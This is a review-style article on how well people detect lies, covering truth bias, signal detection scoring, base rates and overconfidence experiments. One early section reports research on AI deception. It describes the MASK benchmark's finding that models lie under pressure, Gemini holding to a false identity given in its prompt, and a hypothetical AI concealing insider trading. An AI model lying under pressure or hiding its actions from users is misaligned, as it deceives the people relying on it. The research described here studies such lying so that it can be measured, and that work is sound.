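# How well people detect deception, and what overconfidence and shared evidence do to their judgement

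## What it means to detect a lie, and how it is measured

Deception detection is a field of psychology and communication research on how people judge whether someone is lying to them. In its standard experiment, some people lie or tell the truth and others judge which they are doing. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, collected 206 reports of such experiments, the earliest from 1941. Researchers also study how much people overrate their own skill and what happens when they pass on a doubtful claim, confront a suspect with evidence, confer with one another or take advice from a machine. More recently, researchers have begun to study how well people can judge what AI systems tell them.

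The subject matters in practice because many institutions rely on unaided human judgement. Bond and DePaulo described American courts as excluding both lie detectors and experts on deception. The courts left jurors to judge a witness's credibility and instructed them to consider the witness's demeanour and manner of testifying.

Research on lie detection generally involves a sender, the person or AI system whose statement is in question, and a judge, whoever decides whether to believe it. The names for these two roles vary across the literature.

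### Falsity, belief and intent

Someone who asks "is this a lie?" is usually asking whether the claim is false, whether the sender believes it is false, and whether the sender means to mislead.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional philosophical definition of lying is making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. The entry illustrates this with a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a prisoner under interrogation sends his guards to a cemetery to look for his comrade, believing the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him. Under the traditional definition, the prisoner lied even though his statement was true.

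A sincere error is the reverse case. In another of the entry's examples, George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. The claim is false, but George believes it, so he has not lied. In a further example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went out with him the night before. Mary means to mislead John without saying anything she believes to be false, which philosophers call paltering.

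Some writers would call Mary a liar too. A common definition in psychology covers any deliberate attempt, without forewarning, to create a belief that the communicator considers untrue, so even silence can be a lie. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates cases that call for different evidence. A fact-checker would catch George and clear Mary and the prisoner, while someone who could read a guilty conscience from a face, if such a person existed, might clear George and catch the other two.

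AI systems make the question of belief much harder. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a case from Google DeepMind, where all three work. They gave Google's Gemini model a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) saying that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini then presented itself as Qwen, and the researchers found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. The claim was false, but it is unclear whether Gemini lied. Smith and colleagues think the prompt probably changed what the model believed, which would put its statement in the same class as George's.

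Other prompts had a different effect. One cast Gemini as a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the President. The model denied the breach, but in the style of a short story, with descriptions of its own steady gaze. When asked to stop role-playing after prompts of this kind, it almost always went back to its real identity. Such a denial may be closer to an actor's lines than to a lie, because an actor knows the lines are untrue and expects the audience to know it too.

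The secret service prompt comes from a test of honesty based on the distinction between falsity and belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, first put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement about some fact. They then ask about the same fact several times without the pressure, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. If the answer given under pressure differs from that belief, they count it as a lie. If the neutral answers contradict one another or show no knowledge, they record that the model has "no belief" on the point and so cannot lie about it. They score accuracy separately, by comparing the neutral answer with the facts. Across 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computing power scored higher on accuracy but tended to score lower on honesty. The test does not check whether a model intends to deceive. Ren and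 colleagues assume this intent because they chose situations in which a false answer could plausibly deceive somebody.

There is now fairly good evidence that strong models have beliefs for such a method to find. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three settings, one of which was screening patients for kidney disease. They put 16 differently framed questions and decisions to the models about each case. From some of a model's answers about a case, they inferred a single number for its degree of belief and used it to predict the other answers. This worked well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones. But the tasks gave the models little reason to hide anything. Smith and colleagues point out that further questioning may not reveal what a model believes when it is keeping up a lie. *The Singapore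 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes honesty as "operationally undefined" wherever researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true.

Intent is also difficult to establish. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a program that flips two coins to complete a pair of sentences, one stating whether it will trade on insider information and the other whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the sentences describe a plan to trade and conceal it. This looks like deceit, but the program did not choose concealment for its effect on anyone. To show intent, an observer has to change what the listener knows, or what the sender stands to gain, and see whether the statement changes too. Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a dog that whines at the door and then only plays in the garden. If the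 dog keeps whining at an owner who has clearly stopped believing it, it has probably learned a habit and is not trying to make the owner believe something.

For a person overseeing an AI system, the question "is this claim false?" will therefore often have an answer even when "is the system lying?" does not.

### The standard experiment

Laboratory researchers avoid most of these puzzles by arranging the lies themselves. In *Deceptively simple* (2013), Wright, Berry and Bird describe a game they devised. Fifty-one volunteers, in groups of five or six, first filled in a questionnaire about ten opinions, such as whether to ban smoking in all public places. Their answers supplied the ground truth, the known facts used to score each verdict. In each round one volunteer, the sender, turned over a card with a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth, then spoke for about 20 seconds in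 favour of a real or pretended opinion. The rest of the group marked "truth" or "lie" on a form. Half of each sender's statements were lies, but nobody told the players this. The most credible sender and the most accurate judge each won £50.

Most experiments involve less contact. The judges typically see or hear a recording of a stranger and have no training or equipment. In a typical study in Bond and DePaulo's collection, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements, each from a different sender and 52 seconds long. Some studies ask judges to rate honesty on a scale instead of giving a plain verdict. Of the 384 groups of judges in the collection, 343 assessed equal numbers of lies and truths.

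Sixteen senders is not many, and accuracy varies more between senders than between judges. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021) reanalysed more than 19,000 verdicts from an experiment in which 50 people judged one another's answers to simple personal questions. The standard deviation of accuracy (a measure of spread) was 3 percentage points across judges and 8 across senders. An unusual result from a study with two or three senders may therefore reflect little more than which senders it used.

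The design also limits what a score can mean. A laboratory lie is normally false, the sender knows it is false, and the sender wants the judge to believe it. The studies therefore leave out people like George and Mary, for whom these three conditions do not all hold. A judge's score measures how well that judge separates outright lies from honest truths, and is at best indirect evidence of how well they spot mistakes or paltering.

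Critics even doubt that an instructed lie is deception, since the volunteer is only doing what the experimenter asks. (The doubt about AI systems playing a role is very similar.) Wright and colleagues reply that jobs, family roles and moral obligations also require people to lie when they would rather not. In their own game, the players who heard the lies had not agreed to be lied to and stood to lose by believing them. They add that most everyday lies matter little. Their reply is persuasive for such lies, but less so for those of a murder suspect.

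### Scoring the verdicts

The simplest score is percentage correct, the share of all verdicts that match the ground truth. With equal numbers of lies and truths, a guesser can expect 50%. Researchers also report separate rates for truths and lies. In Bond and DePaulo's review, judges correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies on average, which gives 54% for an even mixture.

The gap between 61% and 47% is called the veracity effect, and it comes largely from a tendency to believe statements. The average judge accepts 61% of truths but also 53% of lies, so about 57% of verdicts are "truth" when only half the statements are true. A general tendency towards either verdict is called a response bias, and a tendency towards "truth" is called a truth bias.

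Discrimination is how well a judge's verdicts separate truths from lies, regardless of the judge's tendency to believe or disbelieve people. Someone who believes everything judges every truth correctly and every lie wrongly, so they have no discrimination.

Researchers use signal detection theory to measure discrimination and bias separately. It is a general account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists medical tests and criminal trials among its applications. When researchers apply it to lies, they assume that every statement leaves the judge with an impression of honesty, strong or weak. Truths leave a slightly stronger impression on average, but the impressions left by truths and lies overlap a great deal. The judge sets a threshold and believes any statement whose impression is above it. Discrimination is the distance between the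 average impressions that truths and lies leave. Response bias depends on where the judge sets the threshold.

The usual measure of discrimination is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(belief rate for truths) − z(belief rate for lies)

A belief rate is the share of statements the judge accepts as true. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. *Can lies be detected unconsciously?* uses this form of the formula. Many other papers use the share of "lie" verdicts instead, which gives the same number.

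On the standard averages, judges believe 61% of truths and 53% of lies. The corresponding z values are 0.28 and 0.08, so d′ is about 0.2. Bond and DePaulo, who calculated d′ separately for each group of judges, found a mean of 0.24. A judge with no bias would be right 69% of the time with a d′ of 1 and 84% of the time with a d′ of 2.

A related statistic, c, measures the bias as half the sum of the same two z values, which here is about 0.18. Zero means no bias, and a positive value means a truth bias under the sign convention in *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*.

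The extra measures are useful because overall accuracy doesn't show whether people lean towards belief or disbelief. The volunteers in Wright and colleagues' game were right 54.1% of the time and had a mean d′ of 0.24, almost exactly the averages in Bond and DePaulo's review. But they classified 57% of lies correctly and only 51% of truths, so they leaned slightly towards disbelief in a competition where they could lose a prize by believing a liar.

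### What changes when lies are rare

The base rate is the share of statements in a set that are in fact lies. Experimenters nearly always fix it at half, and nobody does so outside the laboratory. Percentage correct depends on it directly:

percentage correct = (share of truths × 61%) + (share of lies × 47%)

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, calls this the Park–Levine probability model, after himself and Hee Sun Park, who had the idea of the veracity effect. As long as judges lean towards belief, their accuracy should rise in a straight line as the share of honest statements grows. Levine, Clare and colleagues tested this prediction in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, using three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose in a straight line each time, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched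 it, and whether or not they already knew the sender.

The table applies the standard averages to 1,000 statements, first with the usual even mixture and then with lies making up only 10%.

| | 500 lies, 500 truths | 100 lies, 900 truths |
|---|---|---|
| Lies called "lie" | 235 | 47 |
| Lies called "truth" | 265 | 53 |
| Truths called "truth" | 305 | 549 |
| Truths called "lie" | 195 | 351 |
| Percentage correct | 54% | 60% |
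| Share of "lie" verdicts that are right | 55% | 12% |
| Share of "truth" verdicts that are right | 54% | 91% |

The calculation assumes that judges stay equally suspicious as lies become rarer. Accuracy then rises from 54% to about 60%, although the judge's discrimination has not changed. That is still not a good result in this setting, because a judge who called every statement true would score 90% and catch nobody. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* reports d′ for this reason. Lies made up about a quarter of the trials in two of its three experiments, so answering "honest" every time would have scored 75%.

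Because of bias, which of two judges scores higher can depend on how many of the statements are lies. Suppose one judge has the average rates above, and the other is equally good at telling lies from truths (the same d′) but far more trusting, accepting 90% of truths and 86% of lies. When half the statements are lies, as in the usual experiment, the trusting judge gets 52% right and the average judge 54%. When one statement in ten is a lie, the trusting judge gets 82% right and the average judge 60%.

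Percentage correct also doesn't show how unreliable an accusation is when lies are rare. The average judge says "lie" to 47% of lies and 39% of truths, so a "lie" verdict is only about 1.2 times as likely for a lie as for a truth. If 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, this judge would call 398 statements lies, and 351 of those would be honest. The verdict raises the chance that a statement is a lie from 10% to just 12%. That may justify checking the claim again, but it is a very poor reason to act against the person who made it.

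## Why people do little better than chance

The average of 54% comes from Bond and DePaulo's analysis of 206 reports, in which 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 statements by 4,435 senders. The judges all had to decide immediately. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which judge and sender knew each other, or in which the judges had a polygraph, special training or advice on what to look for.

The results are fairly uniform. Average accuracy in groups of judges ranges from 31% to 73%, but half of the groups averaged between 50% and 58%, and the extremes come from small studies. In one of the largest studies, 161 judges made 10,304 judgements, of which 54.3% were correct. Journals' preference for striking results doesn't seem to have distorted the average, because 73 of the reports were unpublished and accuracy in them was about the same.

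Judges have some ability to tell truths from lies. Researchers often express a difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. For judgements of truths and lies, Bond and DePaulo found a d of about 0.4, larger than roughly 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. This describes the same performance as the 54% accuracy rate. Judges believe truths more often than lies, but by less than ten percentage points. That gap is fairly large relative to the spread among judges, but too small to be of much use to any of them.

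### Professionals and gifted judges

Police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors meet liars at work, but they tell lies from truth little or no better than other people. The collection includes 2,842 people from such occupations. In 20 comparisons where professionals and other people judged the same statements, the professionals did very slightly worse, by a margin well within chance. Across all the studies, professionals averaged 54.5% accuracy and everyone else 53.3%, but the lead shrank to half a point once Bond and DePaulo allowed for differences in study design. The professionals were also more suspicious, believing 52% of statements, compared with 56% for other people.

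People may learn so little from experience because they rarely find out when they have misjudged someone. An officer who believes a liar, for example, may never discover the mistake. Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expression, listed poor feedback as one reason people miss lies.

Few individuals seem to be especially good at detecting lies either. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, cite a second meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, from 2008, for the finding that people barely differ in this ability. Luck can produce the high scores that do occur. Suppose every judge has a 54% chance of being right about each of 16 statements. About 7% of judges will then get 12 or more right, a score of at least 75%. In a typical study with 41 judges, about three would look like experts, but their scores would probably fall back to the average on the next 16 statements.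 Bond and DePaulo give much the same explanation for occasional reports of 70% accuracy, which come from short tests and cover only some of the judges who took them.

### Whether higher stakes make lies easier to spot

Ekman and others have objected that many laboratory lies are trivial. A liar with a lot to lose may feel fear, guilt or shame and have to hide it, so a serious lie should give judges more clues than a pretended opinion about smoking.

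Bond and DePaulo found 20 studies in which the experimenters varied how much the senders wanted to be believed. Judges in these studies separated lies from truths slightly better when the senders were motivated (d = 0.17). But across all the studies in the collection, accuracy was nearly the same, at 53.4% for senders with no special motivation and 53.9% for motivated ones.

Motivation has a clearer effect on how honest people seem. Judges believed 57% of statements from unmotivated senders and 53% from motivated ones. When judges watched silent video, the figures were 54% and 47%, but motivation made no difference to how honest senders sounded. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people imagine liars as anxious and ashamed, and that anyone afraid of not being believed starts to look that way, even when telling the truth. If so, higher stakes may put honest suspects at risk of being disbelieved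 as much as they help to expose guilty ones.

Liars in laboratory experiments have much less at stake than someone facing prison, so researchers have also studied murderers' lies, lies told to lovers and deceit during criminal interrogations. According to Bond and DePaulo, accuracy in judging high-stakes lies is also within a few points of 50%. They describe how researchers have repeatedly blamed some feature of the standard experiment for the low scores, corrected it and run a new study. Accuracy sometimes rises, but never enough to be of much practical use.

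Other changes to the experiment also have small effects. Judges who had already been exposed to a sender got 56% right, compared with 52% for those who had not. Unprepared lies were a little easier to detect than prepared ones.

### Wrong cues or weak cues

Researchers have two main explanations for the low scores. The first is that judges look for the wrong things. Hartwig and Bond cite a survey of 58 countries, in 51 of which people named avoiding eye contact more often than any other sign of lying. Yet DePaulo and colleagues reviewed 158 cues in 2003 and found that avoiding eye contact was not a valid sign. If mistaken beliefs are the problem, teaching people better cues should help. The second explanation is that liars and honest people behave so similarly that even a well-informed judge has little evidence to use.

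Hartwig and Bond tested these explanations with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to study judgements that people make from uncertain signs, such as a doctor's estimate of whether a patient has cancer. The model links the sender to the judge through cues, and each cue has two correlations, one with lying and one with being judged a liar. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.) For example, lies tend to contain less detail, so the amount of detail in a statement has a correlation of −0.20 with lying. Its correlation with being judged a liar is −0.37. Judges are therefore right to associate less detail with lying, but detail is more strongly related to their verdicts than to actual lying.

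The model can also combine several cues. If accuracy is the correlation between actual lying and the judges' verdicts, it is approximately the product of three numbers:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of verdicts × match

The predictability of lying is how well the best combination of cues picks out the liars. The predictability of verdicts is how well the same cues, combined in the way that best fits the judges, pick out the people they disbelieve. It is low if judges use the cues inconsistently. The match is the correlation between these two sets of predictions, and it is high if judges give the cues roughly the relative weights they deserve. Hartwig and Bond estimated the first number from 59 groups of senders and the second from 30, and arrived at:

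0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The match is the highest of the three numbers, and it would be low if judges relied on the wrong cues. Raising it to 1 would lift accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. In lens-model studies of other subjects, the first number, which measures predictability, averages 0.80. If lying were that predictable, the same judges would reach 0.47.

The 0.93 figure is less certain than it looks. Hartwig and Bond calculated it by dividing the known accuracy by the other two numbers, which assumes that the part of lying the cues don't predict is unrelated to the part of the verdicts they don't predict. If the two are slightly related, as they are in other fields, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Even then, the full equation implies that a perfect match would raise accuracy to at most 0.27, so weak cues remain the bigger obstacle.

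Comparisons of single cues support the same conclusion. Hartwig and Bond compared how strongly each of 57 cues correlated with lying and with being judged a liar. The more strongly a cue correlated with one, the more strongly it tended to correlate with the other (r = 0.59). This relation rose to 0.72 in 25 groups of senders for which researchers had measured both correlations in the same study. But the cues predicted judgements much better than they predicted lies, with an average strength of 0.25 for judgements and 0.09 for lies. There was no evidence that judges mistook signs of honesty for signs of lying.

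People don't seem to follow even their own stated beliefs about how liars behave. Eye contact had a correlation of only −0.15 with being judged a liar, compared with 0.59 for seeming incompetent and 0.49 for seeming ambivalent. Averting one's eyes therefore matters much less to judges than they think, though these correlations don't establish that the impression of incompetence came before the disbelief.

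In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people whether liars show more or less of 17 features of speech, such as detail, coherence and contradictions. Each person then judged eight accounts of an unpleasant experience, half of them invented. On average, they were right about only five or six of the 17 features. For detail, 35% expected less from liars and 37% expected more. Yet in Hartwig and Bond's much larger set of studies, judges tended to disbelieve statements that lacked detail. People may use detail as a cue without being able to say whether more or less of it suggests lying.

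More accurate beliefs helped little. People who held them rated true accounts as slightly more credible, but the correlation was 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in those ratings. The accuracy of people's beliefs was unrelated to their ratings of invented accounts, and its link with their true-or-false verdicts was not statistically significant. The participants had read the list of features just before they began judging, which should have helped anyone who knew the right answers. As a group they classified 59% of truths and 38% of lies correctly, slightly less than half overall.

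Any cues to deception seem to lie mostly in speech. In Bond and DePaulo's collection, judges were right 50.5% of the time when they saw a silent video, 53% when they only listened, and 54% when they had both sound and picture. Judges who read a transcript did about as well as those who heard or watched a recording with sound. Bogaard and colleagues also found no difference between transcripts, audio and video with sound.

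Published studies may overstate even the weak cues. In *Lessons from Pinocchio* (2019), the psychologist Timothy Luke argued that small samples and selective publication have inflated many of the reported effects. In a small study, a cue reaches statistical significance only if its measured effect is large, and chance will sometimes make it large. If researchers then publish mainly their significant results, the average published effect overstates the real one. Luke's simulations suggested that the existing studies can't distinguish genuine cues from flukes.

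This argument strengthens the case for the second explanation, since Hartwig and Bond took their evidence about cues from studies of the same kind. It is also a problem for anyone who hopes to train people to detect lies by teaching them the valid cues, because it is unclear which cues are valid. Hartwig and Bond think it would help more to make liars and honest people behave differently from each other, which some methods of questioning try to do.

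### Why people lean towards belief

Weak cues explain why judges have trouble telling lies from truths, but not why they call about 57% of statements true. To explain this, Levine (2014) proposed truth-default theory, which holds that people in conversation presume honesty without thinking about it. They don't consider that someone might be lying until something makes them suspicious, such as an apparent motive to deceive.

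Levine first saw this bias as lazy thinking and a direct cause of poor lie detection, but he came to regard it as useful. Communication could hardly function if people withheld belief from every remark, and most people are honest most of the time. Levine says the average number of lies per day is misleading because a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. *What's New with Tim (Jan. 2025)* (Levine, 2025) lists later work by Kim Serota and colleagues on the same pattern, covering seven studies from five continents.

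If lies are this concentrated, believing people by default works well with most people and badly with the few who lie often. Liars can also choose their targets. Bond and DePaulo point out that liars should prefer settings where people are trusting, so a low overall rate of lying is little reassurance to someone they have reason to target.

Truth bias seems to have little effect on overall accuracy in experiments. Across Bond and DePaulo's studies, the share of statements that judges accepted as true was unrelated to the share they judged correctly. An unbiased judge with the average d′ of 0.24 would score 54.8%, and the judges scored 54.5%. Without the bias, they would have caught more liars but also accused more honest people, making almost the same number of mistakes.

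In *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), Levine and Serota reanalyse the 2006 data from the viewpoint of truth-default theory. They focus on truth bias, the veracity effect and the consequences of testing people on equal numbers of truths and lies. The same judges would score higher than 54% if fewer of the statements were lies.

Laboratory studies may also understate how trusting people are, because asking someone whether a statement is a lie prompts them to consider that it might be. There is some evidence that people are more trusting in conversation. Judges who had talked with the sender believed 65% of statements, while judges who watched the sender talk to someone else believed 56%.

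It is unclear how robust the bias is. In Levine's first experiment, even the participants he had made highly suspicious leaned towards belief, and he has never found a leaning towards disbelief in his own data. But the players in Wright and colleagues' game, who knew that everyone at the table would try to deceive them at some point, leaned slightly towards disbelief.

*The Source of the Truth Bias* suggests that people lean towards believing statements because the statements seem internally consistent. Some psychologists think instead that belief comes quickly and doubt takes more effort, in which case the bias should fade as judges get more time to think. In three experiments the bias did decline, but the decline was unrelated to the time available. A fourth experiment supported the consistency explanation. If it is right, judges presumably believe so many lies because a competent lie is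 as consistent as the truth.

### Judging news instead of people

In most of these experiments, the judge has nothing to check the statement against, because senders talk about their own opinions or their own past and only they know the truth. News readers are in a better position because they can check whether a headline fits what they already know.

People seem to be better at judging news than at detecting lies. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. On average, participants rated true news as more accurate than false news, with a d of 1.12. That is nearly three times the d of about 0.4 for lies, although the comparison is rough because the two sets of studies differ so much. Of 303 separate estimates, 298 were in that direction, and about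 80% of the participants for whom Pfänder and Altay had full data rated true news above false.

Knowledge of the subject is a plausible reason, but Pfänder and Altay did not test it directly. They found no significant difference between studies that showed each item's source and studies that didn't, so readers probably weren't relying only on the outlet's reputation. They may still have relied on style, because false news tends to be more sensational and surprising than true news, and a reader could notice this without knowing anything about the events. Some participants may also have already seen a fact-checker's verdict.

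The choice of news items is a more serious problem for the comparison. Most of the studies took their false items from fact-checking websites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, which may favour claims that are fairly easy to recognise as false. Three articles avoided this by automatically collecting headlines as news outlets published them and having participants and fact-checkers (or the researchers) rate them soon afterwards. People in those studies were worse at telling true from false. Their advantage in judging news over detecting lies is therefore likely to be smaller for ordinary, fresh news than the average suggests.

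When students record true and false accounts of news events on video, viewers are not much better than chance at telling which is which, even though the subject is public. They may know nothing about the event, and then they have only the speaker to judge.

The tendency to believe also disappears in most of the news studies. Participants were slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news (d = 0.32). Pfänder and Altay had predicted this, partly because trust in journalism is low and many of the studies presented the items as social media posts. People were much more sceptical of news that went against their own political side, but they told true from false about equally well whichever side it favoured. In the three articles with automatically collected headlines, people leaned towards belief, so the scepticism may depend on which false stories researchers choose.

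Bond and DePaulo's main reservation about research on lies is also that judges have little to compare a statement with. Experimenters make people decide on the spot, without looking anything up, and usually hide any motive the sender has for lying. Outside the laboratory, people who describe how they discovered a lie rarely say the liar's behaviour gave it away at the time. They mostly found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or somebody else.

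## Overconfidence in judging lies

If most lies come to light through later evidence, it matters whether people look for that evidence. Someone who already feels sure has little reason to look. Researchers have therefore compared how accurately people detect lies with how accurate they think they are.

### What counts as overconfidence

Overconfidence covers three errors, which Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) distinguish in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* Overestimation is believing that one got more answers right than one did, as when a judge classifies 10 of 20 statements correctly but thinks it was 13. Overplacement is overrating one's performance relative to others, as when a judge in the bottom quarter claims to be in the top half. Overprecision is excessive certainty in a single answer. These errors need not occur together. After a very hard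 test, people may overestimate their own score and still wrongly think that most others beat them.

Stated confidence can be assessed on calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of verdicts that are correct, so a well-calibrated judge is right on 70% of the verdicts they call 70% certain. Resolution is whether the verdicts a judge is surer of are more often right. A judge who says "54% sure" every time and is right 54% of the time has perfect calibration but no resolution, because nobody can use that number to pick out the verdicts more likely to be right. A judge who is right on 70% of the verdicts they call 90% certain, and on 50% of those they call 70% certain, has poor calibration but useful resolution.

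The Brier score measures both at once. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability of being right and what happened, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

70% sure and right: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

70% sure and wrong: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

A lower Brier score is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Someone who always says 66% but is right only half the time scores about 0.28, which is worse because their confidence is unjustified.

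### Two experiments with paid judges

*Mistakes, Overconfidence, and the Effect of Sharing on Detecting Lies* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) reports results close to those last figures for people who were paid both to judge well and to assess their own judgement correctly.

The researchers first filmed the senders. Each looked for 30 seconds at a screen that was either blank or showed a picture and short description of a news event from the *New York Times*. Senders who saw an event had to describe it. Those who saw a blank screen could say so or make up an event, and they earned $10 if a viewer believed they had seen a real one. The true accounts included one about a museum mixing old and new art and another about rumours and violence in Sri Lanka. The invented events included a fire in a city, children on a playground and a group of men in their fifties who had played tag since school.

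Serra-Garcia and Gneezy recruited judges online to decide whether a sender had really seen a news event on their screen. Following the news did not help much, because a sender could lie by describing a real event they had not been shown. One sender with a blank screen described the September 11 attacks, and judges called the account a lie 53% of the time.

In Experiment 1, 572 judges watched the same 20 videos, half of them true, and could win $5 for correctly judging one video chosen at random. Beforehand, 192 of the judges learned that every sender would appear twice, once telling the truth and once lying. The other 380 were not told this. Because Experiment 1 had only ten senders, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy filmed 84 more videos for Experiment 2 and showed eight of them to each of 1,056 new judges.

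After each block of four or five videos, the judges estimated how many of their verdicts in that block were correct. In Experiment 1, they earned another $1 if their estimate was exactly right. The table gives the judges' average accuracy and the average accuracy they estimated.

| | Judges | Verdicts each | Correct | Believed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, base rate not given | 380 | 20 | 50.4% | 66% |
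| Experiment 1, base rate given | 192 | 20 | 51.2% | 64% |
| Experiment 2 | 1,056 | 8 | 53.2% | 65% |

Judges were even worse at telling true accounts from invented ones than in most studies of lie detection. In Experiment 1, they believed 47.4% of the true accounts and 46.7% of the invented ones, a d′ of about 0.02. In Experiment 2, d′ was about 0.17. Yet the judges often agreed about whom to believe. In Experiment 1, 89% correctly rejected an invented story about a playground, but 85% also rejected a truthful description of four plates of shells, and only 23% rejected an invented account of a city fire.

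Men believed on average that they were right about 67.2% of the videos, and women 63.5%, so both sexes overestimated. These beliefs were almost unrelated to actual accuracy. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's analysis, a judge who got every video in a block right would have claimed a score less than two percentage points higher than one who got every video wrong, and even that difference could have been due to chance. Estimates also barely changed with practice. Judges in the first group claimed 3.4 correct out of five in the first block and 3.3 in the last, though they received no feedback to learn from.

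The payment rule may have slightly inflated judges' estimates of their own accuracy in Experiment 1. It rewarded them for naming the single most likely number of correct answers, and someone guessing at five videos is equally likely to get two or three right. A judge who knew they were guessing could therefore reasonably have said three, or 60%. Experiment 2 largely removes this problem because a guesser's most likely score on four videos is two, or 50%. The judges still estimated 2.6 on average, or 65%.

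At the end of Experiment 1, the judges also guessed which quarter of the participants they ranked in, and earned another $1 if they were right. Fewer than 1.6% placed themselves in the bottom quarter.

Finally, the judges picked three of their verdicts to bet on, earning extra money if they were right. This tested resolution, since judges with any sense of which of their verdicts were better should have bet on those. The verdicts they chose were correct no more often than chance. More judges bet on their verdict about the video of the shells, which most of them got wrong, than on their verdict about the playground story, which most of them got right. In Experiment 2, where judges bet on a single verdict, they did no better.

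### Which cues the judges followed

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also looked for cues that could have helped the judges. They used software to measure facial expressions, gaze and head position in 102 of the 104 videos, counted the words and scored how positive the language was. They then estimated how each feature related to lying and to the judges' verdicts.

Judges tended to believe longer accounts, which were more often false. They distrusted senders who looked happy, although happy expressions had no clear relation to lying. Senders who looked to the left more often were more likely to be telling the truth, but judges ignored this cue. According to Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, someone who weighted all the cues correctly would have been right about 60% of the time.

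This conflicts with the lens-model analysis by Hartwig and Bond, in which judges already weighted the cues roughly correctly and had almost nothing to gain from better weights. The 60% figure is the weaker evidence, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy did not test their weights on new videos and their fullest model fits 20 features to 102 videos. With so many features and so few videos, some features will correlate with lying by chance, and weights that rely on those correlations will do worse on new senders.

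Some of the cues may also be specific to this set-up. A sender with a real headline on the screen has something to read, which could draw the eyes to one side and interrupt speech, while a sender facing a blank screen can simply talk. If that is why the false accounts were longer, length would be a poor sign of lying elsewhere. In Hartwig and Bond's collection, lies tended to contain less detail, though a long account is not necessarily a detailed one.

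Even if the 60% figure is right, a judge who used every measured cue perfectly would still have been wrong about two videos in five, and would have judged fewer correctly than the real judges thought they had.

### Whether the judges were making a mistake

Benoît and Dubra (2011) argued in *Apparent Overconfidence*, about findings of this kind, that it can be rational for nearly everyone to think they are probably outside the bottom quarter, even though only three quarters of people can be.

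Benoît and colleagues give the example of drivers who don't at first know how skilled they are. A third are unskilled and have an 80% chance of causing an accident in a given year, a third are average and have a 40% chance, and a third are highly skilled and never cause one. After a year, 60% of drivers have caused no accident. Under Bayes' rule for updating probabilities in light of evidence, each of these drivers should now see a 5/9 chance of being highly skilled, a 3/9 chance of being average and a 1/9 chance of being unskilled. So 60% of drivers correctly conclude that they are more likely than not to be in the top third, although many of them are not.

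There is a limit to how far this can go. Suppose a share *x* of a population believe that they have at least a probability *q* of being in the top *y*. Benoît and colleagues prove that rational people could hold such beliefs only if

*q* × *x* ≤ *y*

The drivers are exactly at the limit, since 5/9 × 3/5 = 1/3. In another of their examples, ten people are about to take a maths test, and six discover that they are the only ones with advanced degrees. Each of the six can reasonably believe they have a 50% chance of finishing in the top three. If seven people believed this, their chances would add up to 3.5 people in the top three, so at least one of them would have to be wrong.

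Researchers can use the rule for a proper test if they know how strongly people hold their beliefs. Benoît and colleagues gave 129 people a choice of two bets before a quiz of maths and logic puzzles. One bet paid $10 for finishing in the top 30% on the quiz, and the other paid $10 with a 50% chance, decided by a draw from a bag of poker chips. Anyone who preferred the quiz bet presumably thought they had at least a 50% chance of reaching the top 30%. If everyone's beliefs were rational, at least half of the people who chose the quiz bet would be expected to finish in the top 30%, so at most 60% of participants would choose it (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3).

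In the first version of their paper, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009) found that participants appeared overconfident but stayed within the limits for rational beliefs. The 2013 version added a second experiment and a stricter test of whether enough of the people who rate themselves highly finish high. Both experiments then showed true overplacement on some tests but not all. Of the other proper tests that Benoît and colleagues cite, two found overplacement and two did not.

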